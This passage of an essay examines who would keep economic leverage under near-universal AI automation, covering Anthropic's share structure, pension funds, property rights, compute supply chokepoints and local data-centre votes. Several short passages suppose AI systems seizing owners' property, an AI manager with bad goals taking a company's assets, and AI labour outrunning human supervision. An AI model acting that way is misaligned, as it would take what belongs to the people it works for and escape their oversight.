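Shareholders can also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, investors in a listed company of this type can sue to enforce that duty if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many pension funds could meet that threshold. But judges give directors wide latitude in striking that balance, and people who own no shares cannot bring such a case.

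Legal control also has limits. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without staff or money. Investors had leverage at the time because OpenAI needed to raise more money.

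### Control at other AI companies

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the directors of the new for-profit company, along with about 26% of the stock. Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation's control therefore comes from its right to appoint directors, as the Anthropic trust's does, though the trust does not own a large stake.

Founders control several other AI companies through shares with extra votes. In 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin had just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the stock. Elon Musk has long held a large majority of the votes at SpaceX with less than half of the shares, and SpaceX now owns his AI company, xAI. At all three companies, the index gives outside shareholders the same result as at Anthropic if Page and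 Brin vote together.

Investors buy shares even when they carry little voting power. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of US companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that most investors will give up control for a good return. It doesn't show that weak shareholders improve a company, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on keeping control.

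### Who owns shares

Share ownership is widespread in the United States but very unequal. In the Federal Reserve's distributional accounts for 2025, the richest 1% of households held about half of all company shares and mutual funds owned by households. The richest 10% held close to 90%, and the poorest half held about 1%.

Those figures leave out shares inside workplace pensions, which the accounts record separately and which reach many more people. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that 21% of families owned shares directly, while 58% owned them either directly or through retirement accounts and funds. Most of the additional families have small holdings. Shareholders are therefore a large holdout group only if the group includes everyone with a retirement account, rather than just people who could live on their shares.

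A pension saver's gain from AI shares depends on the type of pension. In a defined-contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), the worker owns an account whose value rises and falls with its investments. A defined-benefit plan promises a pension based on salary and years of service. If the plan's AI shares rise sharply, it becomes better funded and the employer may be able to contribute less, but a retired teacher's monthly payment usually stays the same.

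Workers and their employers pay into pension funds while the workers are employed, so near-universal automation would stop most new contributions. People who already had savings would keep them, while those who reached adulthood afterwards would have little chance to build any.

### Who votes pension shares

North Carolina's public pension fund, which covers teachers and other public employees, held Anthropic stock, as did PKA, a Danish pension fund for health and social care workers. Teachers and nurses therefore had a stake in one of the companies that could automate their work.

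Few pension fund members have any say in how their fund votes. Its trustees or an equivalent board decide, and they may delegate the decision to the asset managers that invest the money. In North Carolina, the elected state treasurer had sole responsibility for the state pension fund's investments for decades, until a 2025 law gave it to a five-member board. Many funds hold their shares through BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street, which vote on their clients' behalf by default, although all three now let some clients choose how to vote.

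If a fund with 500,000 members owned 0.1% of an AI company worth $1.5 trillion, its stake would be worth $1.5 billion, or $3,000 per member. Before Anthropic listed, its expected valuation was about that of this company. Under Anthropic's voting rules, the fund would have no power over a general vote, whether it held Class A or Class N shares.

Trustees also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the interests of the fund's members. US law requires trustees of private pension plans to act solely to provide benefits, and in 2014 the Supreme Court interpreted "benefits" to mean financial benefits. State laws set similar duties for most public funds. Trustees can therefore press a company for better safety testing or an independent chair if they believe lawsuits, accidents or poor oversight threaten its long-term value. They would have a weak legal case for asking the company to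 give up profit so that members could keep their jobs.

Some investors argue for a broader view of fiduciary duty. A large pension fund owns part of almost every company, so it loses if one of them makes money by damaging the rest. On this reasoning, trustees could oppose a reckless AI release that would raise the developer's profits but endanger the wider economy. They would have much less reason to protect workers from automation, because replacing workers could raise profits across the whole portfolio, so a fund that followed its duty strictly might finance the automation of its own members' jobs.

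### What shareholder campaigns have achieved

The best-known recent shareholder victory came at the oil company ExxonMobil in 2021. Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of the shares, argued that Exxon was badly prepared for a shift away from fossil fuels. It won three of the twelve board seats after large pension funds and the three big asset managers backed some or all of its candidates. Exxon had one vote per share and no controlling owner, so a tiny shareholder could win by persuading larger ones. But the campaign changed the board more than the business, and two years later Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer, a major shale oil producer, for about $60 billion.

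Shareholder campaigns about AI have so far asked for less. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, proposed that Apple report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had already adopted. About 37% of votes supported the proposal. Such a result can embarrass managers into concessions, but most US shareholder proposals are advisory, so even a majority would not have forced Apple to act.

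A founder who controls most of a company's votes can defeat a proposal even if the outside shareholders all support it. Meta investors have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. In some years, the holders of most shares outside Zuckerberg's control voted for the proposal, but his votes defeated it every time.

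## Whether property rights would protect owners who contribute nothing

Shareholders with no effective vote can still grow rich, provided the company keeps paying them and nobody takes the money. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano describes the simplest model of how such owners could keep their position, in which whoever controls resources today controls what those resources produce, and so controls tomorrow's resources too. He calls the model naive and says it fits the past badly, but he thinks AI could make it fit better.

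For owners who do no work, the argument needs three premises:

1. Courts and police will enforce the owners' title.
2. Whoever controls the police and army gains more by respecting property than by taking it.
3. Owners can direct the machines that manage their assets, or at least check what the machines are doing.

### Why ownership could count for more than it does now

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that wealth will count for more once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human labour. L Rudolf L is the pen name of Rudolf Laine, who later co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*. He points out that rich people often struggle to turn money into results today, because exceptional talent is hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for the highest bidder. His example is SpaceX, which overtook Jeff Bezos's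 rocket company, Blue Origin, despite Bezos's fortune, though one reader disputed that SpaceX was ever the poorer company. Laine argues that with AI, anyone who could pay for the computers could run thousands of copies of the best engineer, so newcomers would lose the one advantage they have over established wealth.

Trammell, who wrote his essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, adds that fortunes would compound without limit. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 30% a year. If one spends 2% of its wealth each year and the other 5%, their fortunes grow by 28% and 25% a year. After a century the thriftier family is about 11 times as rich, though neither has worked. In the past, poorer people could catch up by earning wages, and heirs who squandered a fortune could earn another. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with those who start out richest and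 save most, especially if they can bind their descendants to keep saving.

The thrifty family would need its property to stay secure for a hundred years, and neither essay assumes it would. Laine cites *The Great Leveler*, a history which found that large falls in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. He thinks such levelling would be unlikely after automation, but also that states would lose much of their reason to care about people. He says only about 13% of people live in liberal democracies. Trammell and Patel want democracies to tax large fortunes heavily.

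### What title is worth

A government can take property without breaking any law. If it taxed land at the rent a data centre would pay, a family whose house stood on a suitable plot would have to sell, even with undisputed legal title. A contributor to the online discussion *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* imagines nobles losing their wealth without a revolution, through laws too complicated for them to follow.

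Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the higher prices could leave some people unable to afford necessities in a rich economy. Large shareholders would be safer, since their income would rise with the economy. Even perfectly enforced property rights might not protect someone with a small fixed pension.

### Why those with force might leave owners alone

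Property rules are useful to whoever runs an economy. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) lists problems caused by unclear ownership, including idle assets, poor upkeep and businesses that cannot borrow because they have no collateral. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AI systems that could own property would have reason to protect everyone's property. He expanded on the argument in an interview with Daniel Filan on episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026).

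Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, which he values at about $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to allow it, and Alaska could not win a war against them. He answers that everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they build stop building. AI systems could reason the same way. Today's best AI will be obsolete one day, so it would not want a rule that lets the strong take property from those who contribute nothing.

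Filan objected that people and AIs might not be in the same position. A group of productive AIs could take everything from those who contribute nothing and carry on trading among themselves. Assadi replied that each AI would expect to stop contributing eventually, so it would have a reason to protect the property of those who already had. His reply works only if AI keeps improving, ageing systems cannot simply upgrade themselves, and many AIs have savings of their own. If every AI obeyed one government, none would have savings to protect, and the people in charge would decide whether owners kept their property.

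Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher who favour similar rights, use game theory to argue that if people and AIs could not make enforceable contracts, each side would do best by disabling the other. Trade would give both sides something to lose. But Assadi notes that in Salib and Goldstein's version AIs still hire people, for instance to maintain data centres, so the argument is less reassuring for owners who have nothing to sell.

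Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest fell by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. A civil war was under way, so confiscation explains only part of the collapse. Later events also fit his argument poorly. The Soviet government allowed private trade again in 1921, and China's government did so after 1978, but neither gave the old landlords their estates back. Both governments found that they needed some property rules, but they could apply those rules to different owners. The benefits of property law therefore give a ruler a stronger reason to protect productive owners than idle ones.

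Owners could also deter the state from seizing their property by threatening to do damage. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep power through their capacity for destruction even when nobody needs their work. In a comment on their essay, a member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team replied that the obvious example, biological weapons, threatens people far more than it threatens a state run on machines. A government that took the threat seriously would also have a reason to keep its population small and closely guarded. In the model of the ceiling on concessions, the threat raises *F*, the cost of coercion, but it also gives the government a reason to spend money on lowering *F*.

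### Whether owners could control their machines

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that owners could lose their position even if nobody took their property. His example is the European aristocracy, which owned most of the land and ran most governments when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance within two centuries. New wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to industrialists who started with little. David Duvenaud, interviewed by Wiblin, makes a similar point about kings, who began with absolute power and became figureheads.

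Beren argues that landowners could not have bought shares in everything new, because the fastest growth tends to happen in young companies that outsiders cannot buy into. He also argues that landowners lacked information. A medieval landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. He had no idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the factory owner kept most of the gain. People investing in businesses that AIs design and run would also not know what those businesses could earn, and so would miss most of the gain.

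Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose the original owners start with all the capital, and each time the economy doubles, a fraction *q* of the growth on their capital goes to newcomers. Their wealth is multiplied by 2 − *q* while the economy is multiplied by 2, so after *n* doublings their share is

(1 − *q*/2)ⁿ

Suppose established owners start with all wealth. If others capture 1% of new wealth, the established owners still own 96% after total wealth doubles eight times. If others capture 50%, the established owners end up with 10%, although they are almost 26 times as rich as when they started. Beren thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of new wealth. He accepts that people might live extremely well on a shrinking share, though they would lose influence. Trammell and Patel expect the opposite trend, because the largest investors have the best access to private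 companies. Poorer owners would lose ground in either case.

One reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and another replied that this counts only the families that survived. One surviving family is the Grosvenors, headed by the Duke of Westminster, who still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. They acquired the land through a marriage in 1677, and it happened to be where newly rich people wanted to live.

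A better objection to Beren is that the industrialists worked for themselves, whereas an AI manager might not. One commenter compared well-aligned AI (AI that reliably does what its owner wants) to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had a share of the industrialists and workers, and that share worked to enrich them. Owners would then lose very little of their wealth. They would not need to understand the business in detail if they could trust AI auditors to check the accounts and could dismiss a bad manager.

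A company's AI would usually take its instructions from executives, and a small shareholder would have no more say over the AI than over the executives. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise AI labour, which would be too fast and complex. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) discusses a man who wants his AI companion to manage money for a child's care after his death, and warns that managing property can quickly turn into holding it.

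Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a type of company that people would own and AIs would run. An AI manager would need a digital certificate to spend the company's money or sign its contracts. They acknowledge that a manager with bad goals could use the certificate to take the assets. They expect other such companies to help stop such theft, because they would all benefit from a working legal order. This might protect the legal order without getting a particular owner's money back, much as the return of private trade in Russia did nothing for the old landlords.

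### Idle owners who were paid, and some who weren't

Land reform has stripped many landlords of estates that other people farmed. After the Second World War, the American occupation authorities had Japan's government buy about a third of the country's farmland at fixed prices and sell it to tenants. Inflation then destroyed most of what the landlords had received. Irish landlords did much better under the Wyndham Act of 1903. The British government lent tenants the money to buy the land and paid the landlords a 12% bonus on top of the price. Neither group did much of the farming, but the Irish landlords had allies in the government and seats in the House of Lords. The American authorities in Japan did not need the landlords' support.

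Bondholders contribute even less than landlords, since they have no property to maintain. Britain paid interest until 2015 on perpetual bonds, some of whose debt dated from the eighteenth century. It had good reason to keep paying, because it kept needing to borrow. The Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' debts in 1918, and more than a million French savers lost their money. In 1996 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle the claims, a tiny fraction of what the bonds had been worth.

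Foreign oil companies had more to bargain with. When Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, the company's British technicians left, the other large oil companies boycotted Iranian oil, and exports nearly stopped. After the United States and Britain backed a coup in 1953, Anglo-Iranian returned with a 40% share in a new consortium. Saudi Arabia took over Aramco more gradually, paid its American shareholders and kept using them to run operations and sell the oil. Mexico's seizure of foreign oilfields in 1938 went worse for the American owners, who settled for about $24 million, far less than they had claimed. By then, securing Mexico's help in the Second World War mattered more to the United States than collecting compensation.

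Sanctions can stop owners from using or profiting from assets they still legally own. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of them at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. The European Union later gave Ukraine most of the profits Euroclear earned on the money, but it hesitated to take the reserves themselves. Belgium feared lawsuits and retaliation, and Euroclear warned that confiscation would frighten other investors. In December 2025 EU leaders chose instead to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the EU's own credit. Concern about how other investors would react helped protect Russia's reserves, even though Russia was unpopular.

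These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, but the owners' usefulness in production explains them poorly. British bondholders and Irish landlords did no work and were paid in full or better. Taking their property, or that of Aramco's shareholders, would have hurt or angered someone the government still needed, whether lenders, political allies or the owners themselves. The Japanese landlords and the French savers had no such protection. A government that could finance itself from its own machines would need lenders less. It would also have less private investment to scare away, so a bad reputation would do it less harm.

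### A disputed dividend

Suppose a company owes a million small shareholders a dividend of $10 billion, or $10,000 each. The commander of an automated police force orders the company to pay the money to the police instead. The shareholders sue and win. Only the police robots can enforce the court's judgment, and they obey the commander.

Whether a commander should back down from seizing the property of owners who do no work depends on what the seizure would cost him. Suppose the property is worth $10 billion, and his force is funded by a 20% tax on an economy that produces $500 billion a year. If frightened investors cut output by 10% for one year, he loses $10 billion in tax revenue and gains nothing overall. If they stay frightened for five years, a 2% fall in output is enough to cancel his gain. But a commander who expects to lose his job next month would ignore the losses in later years.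 And if he convinced productive investors that he would only ever rob people who do no work, output might hardly fall at all.

The shareholders have a lot of money between them but few useful ways to spend it. If a tenth of them gave $1,000 each, they would raise $100 million for lawyers and publicity, but their lawyers have already won in court, so spending more on them would help little. Each shareholder would also be tempted to let the others pay.

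Suppose the robots stop working unless a court renews their access codes every month. The commander then has to pay the shareholders, although they are no more useful than before, because the court's leverage over him protects their property. Suppose instead that the company makes the robots' batteries, and a replacement supplier would take two years to set up. The shareholders could then threaten to stop deliveries, as long as they could agree to do it and they controlled the factory's machines.

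## Owners of land, energy, data centres and chip plants

The battery maker in the last example has leverage because the police commander would need two years to find another supplier. A chokepoint is an input that has few suppliers, has no close substitute and takes a long time to replace. A town's only bakery is not a chokepoint, because a competitor could open within months if the bakery doubled its prices. Owners of land, energy, data centres and chip plants all supply things that AI needs and could earn more as wages fall, but only some of them own a chokepoint.

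### Rent on things that nobody can make more of

Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep an asset in use, and owners earn it because the asset's supply cannot easily grow. A plot in central London would exist whether or not anyone paid for it, so nearly everything a tenant pays for the bare ground is economic rent.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explain how owners of scarce inputs could gain at workers' expense. Machines that do workers' jobs do not necessarily lower wages if nothing else is scarce, because each worker still produces as much as before. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, every new machine competes with workers for it, so land becomes more expensive and wages fall.

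Suppose an economy has 100 units of land (*N*), 100 workers (*L*) and a growing number of machines (*M*) that each do one worker's job. Output is *N*^0.2 × (*L* + *M*)^0.8, and each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output.

| Machines | Output | Total land rent | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 900 | 631 | 126 | 0.50 |
| 9,900 | 3,981 | 796 | 0.32 |

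Landowners end up with 40 times as much income, while each worker's income falls by 60%. The formula keeps landowners' share of output at 20%, and most of the rest goes to the owners of the machines. If machines were poorer substitutes for land, the landowners' share would also rise.

Energy is less scarce than land in the long run, since people can build more solar panels and reactors. Owners of existing power stations earn rent only while construction lags behind demand.

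Most landowners could grow rich from high rents under near-universal automation and still have no leverage. If a thousand people own suitable plots and one refuses to lease, the builder can lease from another.

### The chain from site to chip

An AI company needs a site with a large power connection, a power station to supply it, and a data centre full of AI chips. Chip plants print the chips' circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project patterns onto silicon. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly. The figures below are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the replacement times are rough estimates.

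| Input | Main suppliers | Time to replace | Who could stop supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with power | Many landowners, few large connections | Up to 7 years for a new connection in northern Virginia | Grid company, local or state government |
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, with most of the market | 3 to 7 years for a new order | The makers; for running plants, their operators and gas suppliers |
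| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with just over 60% of the cloud market | 1 to 3 years | The operator, or whoever supplies its power |
| Advanced chips | TSMC of Taiwan, about 90% | 3 to 5 years for a new plant | TSMC's managers and engineers; Taiwan; the United States |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands, 100% | Perhaps 10 years | ASML; the Dutch and US governments |
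| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly 100% | 2 to 3 years for a new plant | The companies; South Korea and the United States |

Land itself is rarely the bottleneck. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, points out that a site with power is worth far more to a builder than an empty field, because it already has a grid connection, permits and equipment. Some builders avoid waiting for a grid connection. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI turned a former factory in Memphis into a giant data centre in 122 days, partly by running gas turbines on the site.

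Governments have more than once decided who the owners of the scarcest inputs could sell to. In 2020 the United States barred chipmakers that used American technology from supplying the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, stopped shipping to Huawei, then its second-largest customer. ASML has never delivered its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not licensed the sale. ASML's shareholders would have earned more if the sales had gone ahead.

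How quickly a stoppage hurts also varies along the chain. If ASML and TSMC stopped delivering tomorrow, every existing chip would go on working. If the electricity stopped, a data centre would shut down once its backup generators ran out of fuel. Suppose an AI company's computers are worth $10 billion a month to it, and new chips add another $0.3 billion a month each month. Losing power costs $10 billion in the first month. Losing the supply of new chips costs only $0.3 billion in the first month, $0.6 billion in the second and so on, so the total after *T* months is

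0.3 × *T*(*T* + 1)/2

That comes to about $23 billion after one year and $90 billion after two. A chip supplier's leverage therefore comes mostly from being hard to replace for years, while a power station's operators could have a great deal of leverage within a day.

### Miners who owned no coal

Coal miners once had leverage that few workers have matched, though they did not own the mines. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that this leverage came from where and how they worked. Miners dug in small groups, far underground and out of managers' sight. Coal then travelled along a few railways and canals to factories, ports and, later, power stations. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could together cut off most of a country's energy, and Mitchell credits this power with helping to win the vote and the welfare state.

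The British state owned the country's coal mines from 1947, but a national miners' strike in 1972 caused power cuts within weeks and won the miners a large pay rise. Two years later another dispute led the prime minister, Edward Heath, to call an election, which he lost.

Oil gave workers fewer such opportunities. It needed fewer workers, and they mostly worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pumps and pipelines replaced much of the labour needed to move it, and a tanker could change course if one port closed. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged Western Europe to switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners.

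His argument explains only part of workers' leverage. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and apartheid South Africa all ran on coal, and their miners did not win democracy. Oil workers have also had leverage at times. Strikes in Iran's oilfields in late 1978 cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah. In both industries, workers needed enough freedom to organise as well as a strategic position.

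The computing supply chain has the same split between owners and operators. In 2025 SK Hynix agreed to pay a tenth of its annual operating profit to staff as bonuses, after its unions threatened to strike. The workers owned little of the company, but they got a share of the extra profit from a memory shortage. Samsung's workers had done less well in July 2024, when thousands of them went on strike and the company reported no disruption to production. Modern chip plants are heavily automated, so they can run for a while with many workers absent.

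If machines took over the remaining work, nobody on the factory floor could stop supply as the miners could. Whoever gave the machines orders could stop it without anyone else's agreement, but a government that controlled the site could try to replace that person.

### What suppliers can enforce by contract

Anthropic's stock market listing made public how an AI company and its suppliers depend on each other. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the payment schedule from the amended prospectus of 10 November. About $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

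Part of the total is a guaranteed minimum. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity. Zinner (2026) adds in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach.

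These terms give suppliers a secure claim to income but less power to withhold supply, since a supplier that cut off a paying customer would breach the contract. Suppliers have the most leverage before they sign. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had secured a large new supply of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, which would start to come online only in 2027. A company that needs computing sooner has few suppliers to choose from. Several suppliers also compete with Anthropic, which has warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

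It is easier to threaten to cancel a contract that has a short notice period. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running. According to Zinner, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027.

The ceiling on concessions gives a rough idea of what that notice could be worth. Anthropic earns a little over two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spends on computing. If that held for SpaceXAI's computers, they would bring in about $3.1 billion a month more than they cost. If Anthropic needed 12 months to replace them, the notice would cover the first three months, and Anthropic would lose 9 × $3.1 billion = $27.9 billion over the other nine. This estimate leaves out Anthropic's other costs, and much of its computing goes to research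 that earns nothing yet, so the true figure could be very different.

SpaceXAI would also lose $3.1 billion a month until it found another use for the computers. It might find one quickly, because SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it could use its computing for its own AI models as well as renting it out (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### If the rent goes unpaid

Suppliers gain more power if Anthropic stops paying. In one deal that Epoch AI describes, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with the chips as collateral. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which helps design the chips and guarantees most of the debt, can take over the lease or arrange a sale. Google has a similar role at Lake Mariner, a data centre site where Anthropic rents through the company Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google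 can pay the missed rent and take over Fluidstack's lease.

A separate agreement lets Anthropic cover some of its chip rent by borrowing up to $42 billion from Broadcom. Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* reports that Anthropic can never draw the loan in cash, and that the interest rate on new borrowing rises from 9% to 13% during a "Breach Period". KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that Anthropic disclosed a risk that some defaults could make much of its lease debt due at once and restrict its use of the Broadcom loan. Anthropic could therefore lose a source of credit when it most needed it.

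The legal owners of the chips are in a weaker position than Broadcom. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (October 2026) describes another company that will use money from banks and an investment firm to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company's investors will have a right to income, but Anthropic will decide what the chips do as long as it keeps up the payments.

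The suppliers depend on Anthropic as well. KSL reports that Anthropic is likely to be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If enough of them did, Anthropic would owe its suppliers money it did not have. The suppliers could repossess the chips, but other AI companies might want fewer of them by then.

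Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and TSMC's investment arm also bought shares alongside the public offering, but those shares carry no general vote, so the companies' leverage comes from what they supply.

### Towns that vote against data centres

Residents can also withhold the permission a data centre needs to be built. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters opposed data centre development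 and that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. Opponents' main complaints included utility bills and pollution.

The measures outside Harwood varied, although Mahoney describes the results as bans or halts to all planned projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans and four that banned only centres using more than 25 megawatts. Some votes in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory. One Wisconsin community gave its voters a say over any development costing more than $450 million, which is closer to a lasting veto.

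A town that can veto a data centre can get at most what it would cost the builder to go elsewhere. Suppose the data centre would earn $30 million a month, and the builder could open at another site two months later for an extra $20 million. The builder would concede at most 30 × 2 + 20 = $80 million, or $4,000 for each of the town's 20,000 residents. If every nearby town also refused, and using the next site delayed opening by 24 months, the maximum would rise to $740 million, or $37,000 per resident. Towns would gain far more by acting together, though each would be tempted to make its own deal.

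Data centre builders already spread their risk across sites. Epoch AI lists five sites in the Fluidstack project, the largest with 30% of the planned capacity, so no single town could stop most of it. Builders can also turn to state or federal government. State legislatures can usually override local planning rules, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make government land available for data centres. However, Trapnell cites a poll in which 71% of Ohio residents favoured a temporary statewide ban, which would be harder to avoid than a ban in one town.

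Residents who can vote to ban new data centres have limited leverage as a holdout group. Any adult who can vote can take part, including people with no savings, and residents could use their veto to win cheaper electricity or a share of the profits for everyone in the town. But their leverage is mostly over new building, since such bans usually leave existing data centres alone, and Ohio already has more than 200. The veto also works only while courts and police enforce it against the builders.

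### What could end a chokepoint

The British miners lost their leverage partly because the government prepared for the strike of 1984–85. It built up large coal stocks at power stations and arranged to burn more oil. Many miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working, and the police kept the roads to their pits open. The strike lasted a year without causing power cuts, and the miners went back without a deal.

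Chip buyers can stockpile. Huawei bought as many chips as it could before the American ban took effect in September 2020. A stockpile is useful for less time in a fast-growing industry, because the buyer needs more chips every year and the stored ones become outdated. Storing enough electricity to run a large data centre for months would be far harder, so a buyer that fears a power cut has to build its own supply.

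High prices attract new suppliers. Governments in the oil exporters' group OPEC quadrupled the price of oil in 1973–74, but buyers then used less and oil companies developed fields in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico. OPEC's share of world production fell from about half to less than a third by 1985. Export controls can also create new suppliers, because they give the excluded country a reason to make its own products. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of chipmaking machine. It had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

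Taking a chip plant by force would be less useful than taking an oilfield. The plant needs spare parts, chemicals and engineers from several countries, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the chipmaking machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. A milder seizure went wrong in 2025, when the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. This protection would weaken if AI could do nearly all work, because an invader with its own AI engineers would need less foreign expertise.

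AI could also help buyers design substitutes. Anthropic already has software that moves its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it depends less on any one of them. But TSMC makes the main processors for all four, so the software does little to reduce dependence on TSMC. A substitute for TSMC would need new plants and machines as well as new designs, and even a perfect design takes time to build and test.

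Shortening the time needed to build a rival supply chain would reduce a chip supplier's leverage by a larger percentage than the time itself, because the buyer's monthly losses grow as a stoppage continues. In the earlier example, a ten-year stoppage would cost the AI company about $2.2 trillion. If AI and robots could build a rival supply chain in two years, the loss would be $90 billion, about 4% as much.

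## Workers chosen because they are human

Workers whose customers insist on a human look harder to replace than a chip plant. AI might one day let a chip buyer replace its supplier in two years instead of ten, but no engineering could make a machine human. These workers' leverage depends on how many customers would insist on a human, how many other people could do the same work, and who would suffer if they stopped working.

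Some customers will pay more for work because a person did it, even when the result is the same. In sport and live performance, audiences pay to watch the person. Chess programs have played better than any human for about twenty years, and the best ones are free, yet fans still follow Magnus Carlsen's games. In care, therapy and ministry, clients want a relationship with someone who knows them and has chosen to give them time. In craft and art, buyers care about an object's origin. They may value a bowl because a potter made it by hand, even if they never meet the potter.

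Many customers choose people today only because machines do the job worse, and they will switch when the machines improve. Cinemas in the 1920s employed thousands of musicians to accompany silent films. When films with recorded sound arrived, most of those musicians lost their jobs within a few years, because audiences had cared more about hearing the music than about having people play it live.

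Experiments can test whether people choose human work because it is better or because a human made it. When people compare human and machine work without knowing which is which, their choices reflect differences in quality. If they value the same work more when they think a person made it, they care that a human made it.

### What buyers do when they know

People often say they would pay for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than for similar work by AI. Experiments with real money have had more mixed results.

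In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in computer games with 1,025 Americans. Human designers, some of them professionals, improved simple games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. A language model also designed games alone, from a single standard prompt and without testing them. Buyers then bid their own bonus money to play a redesigned game instead of the basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. Professionals did better than amateurs but worse than the AI.

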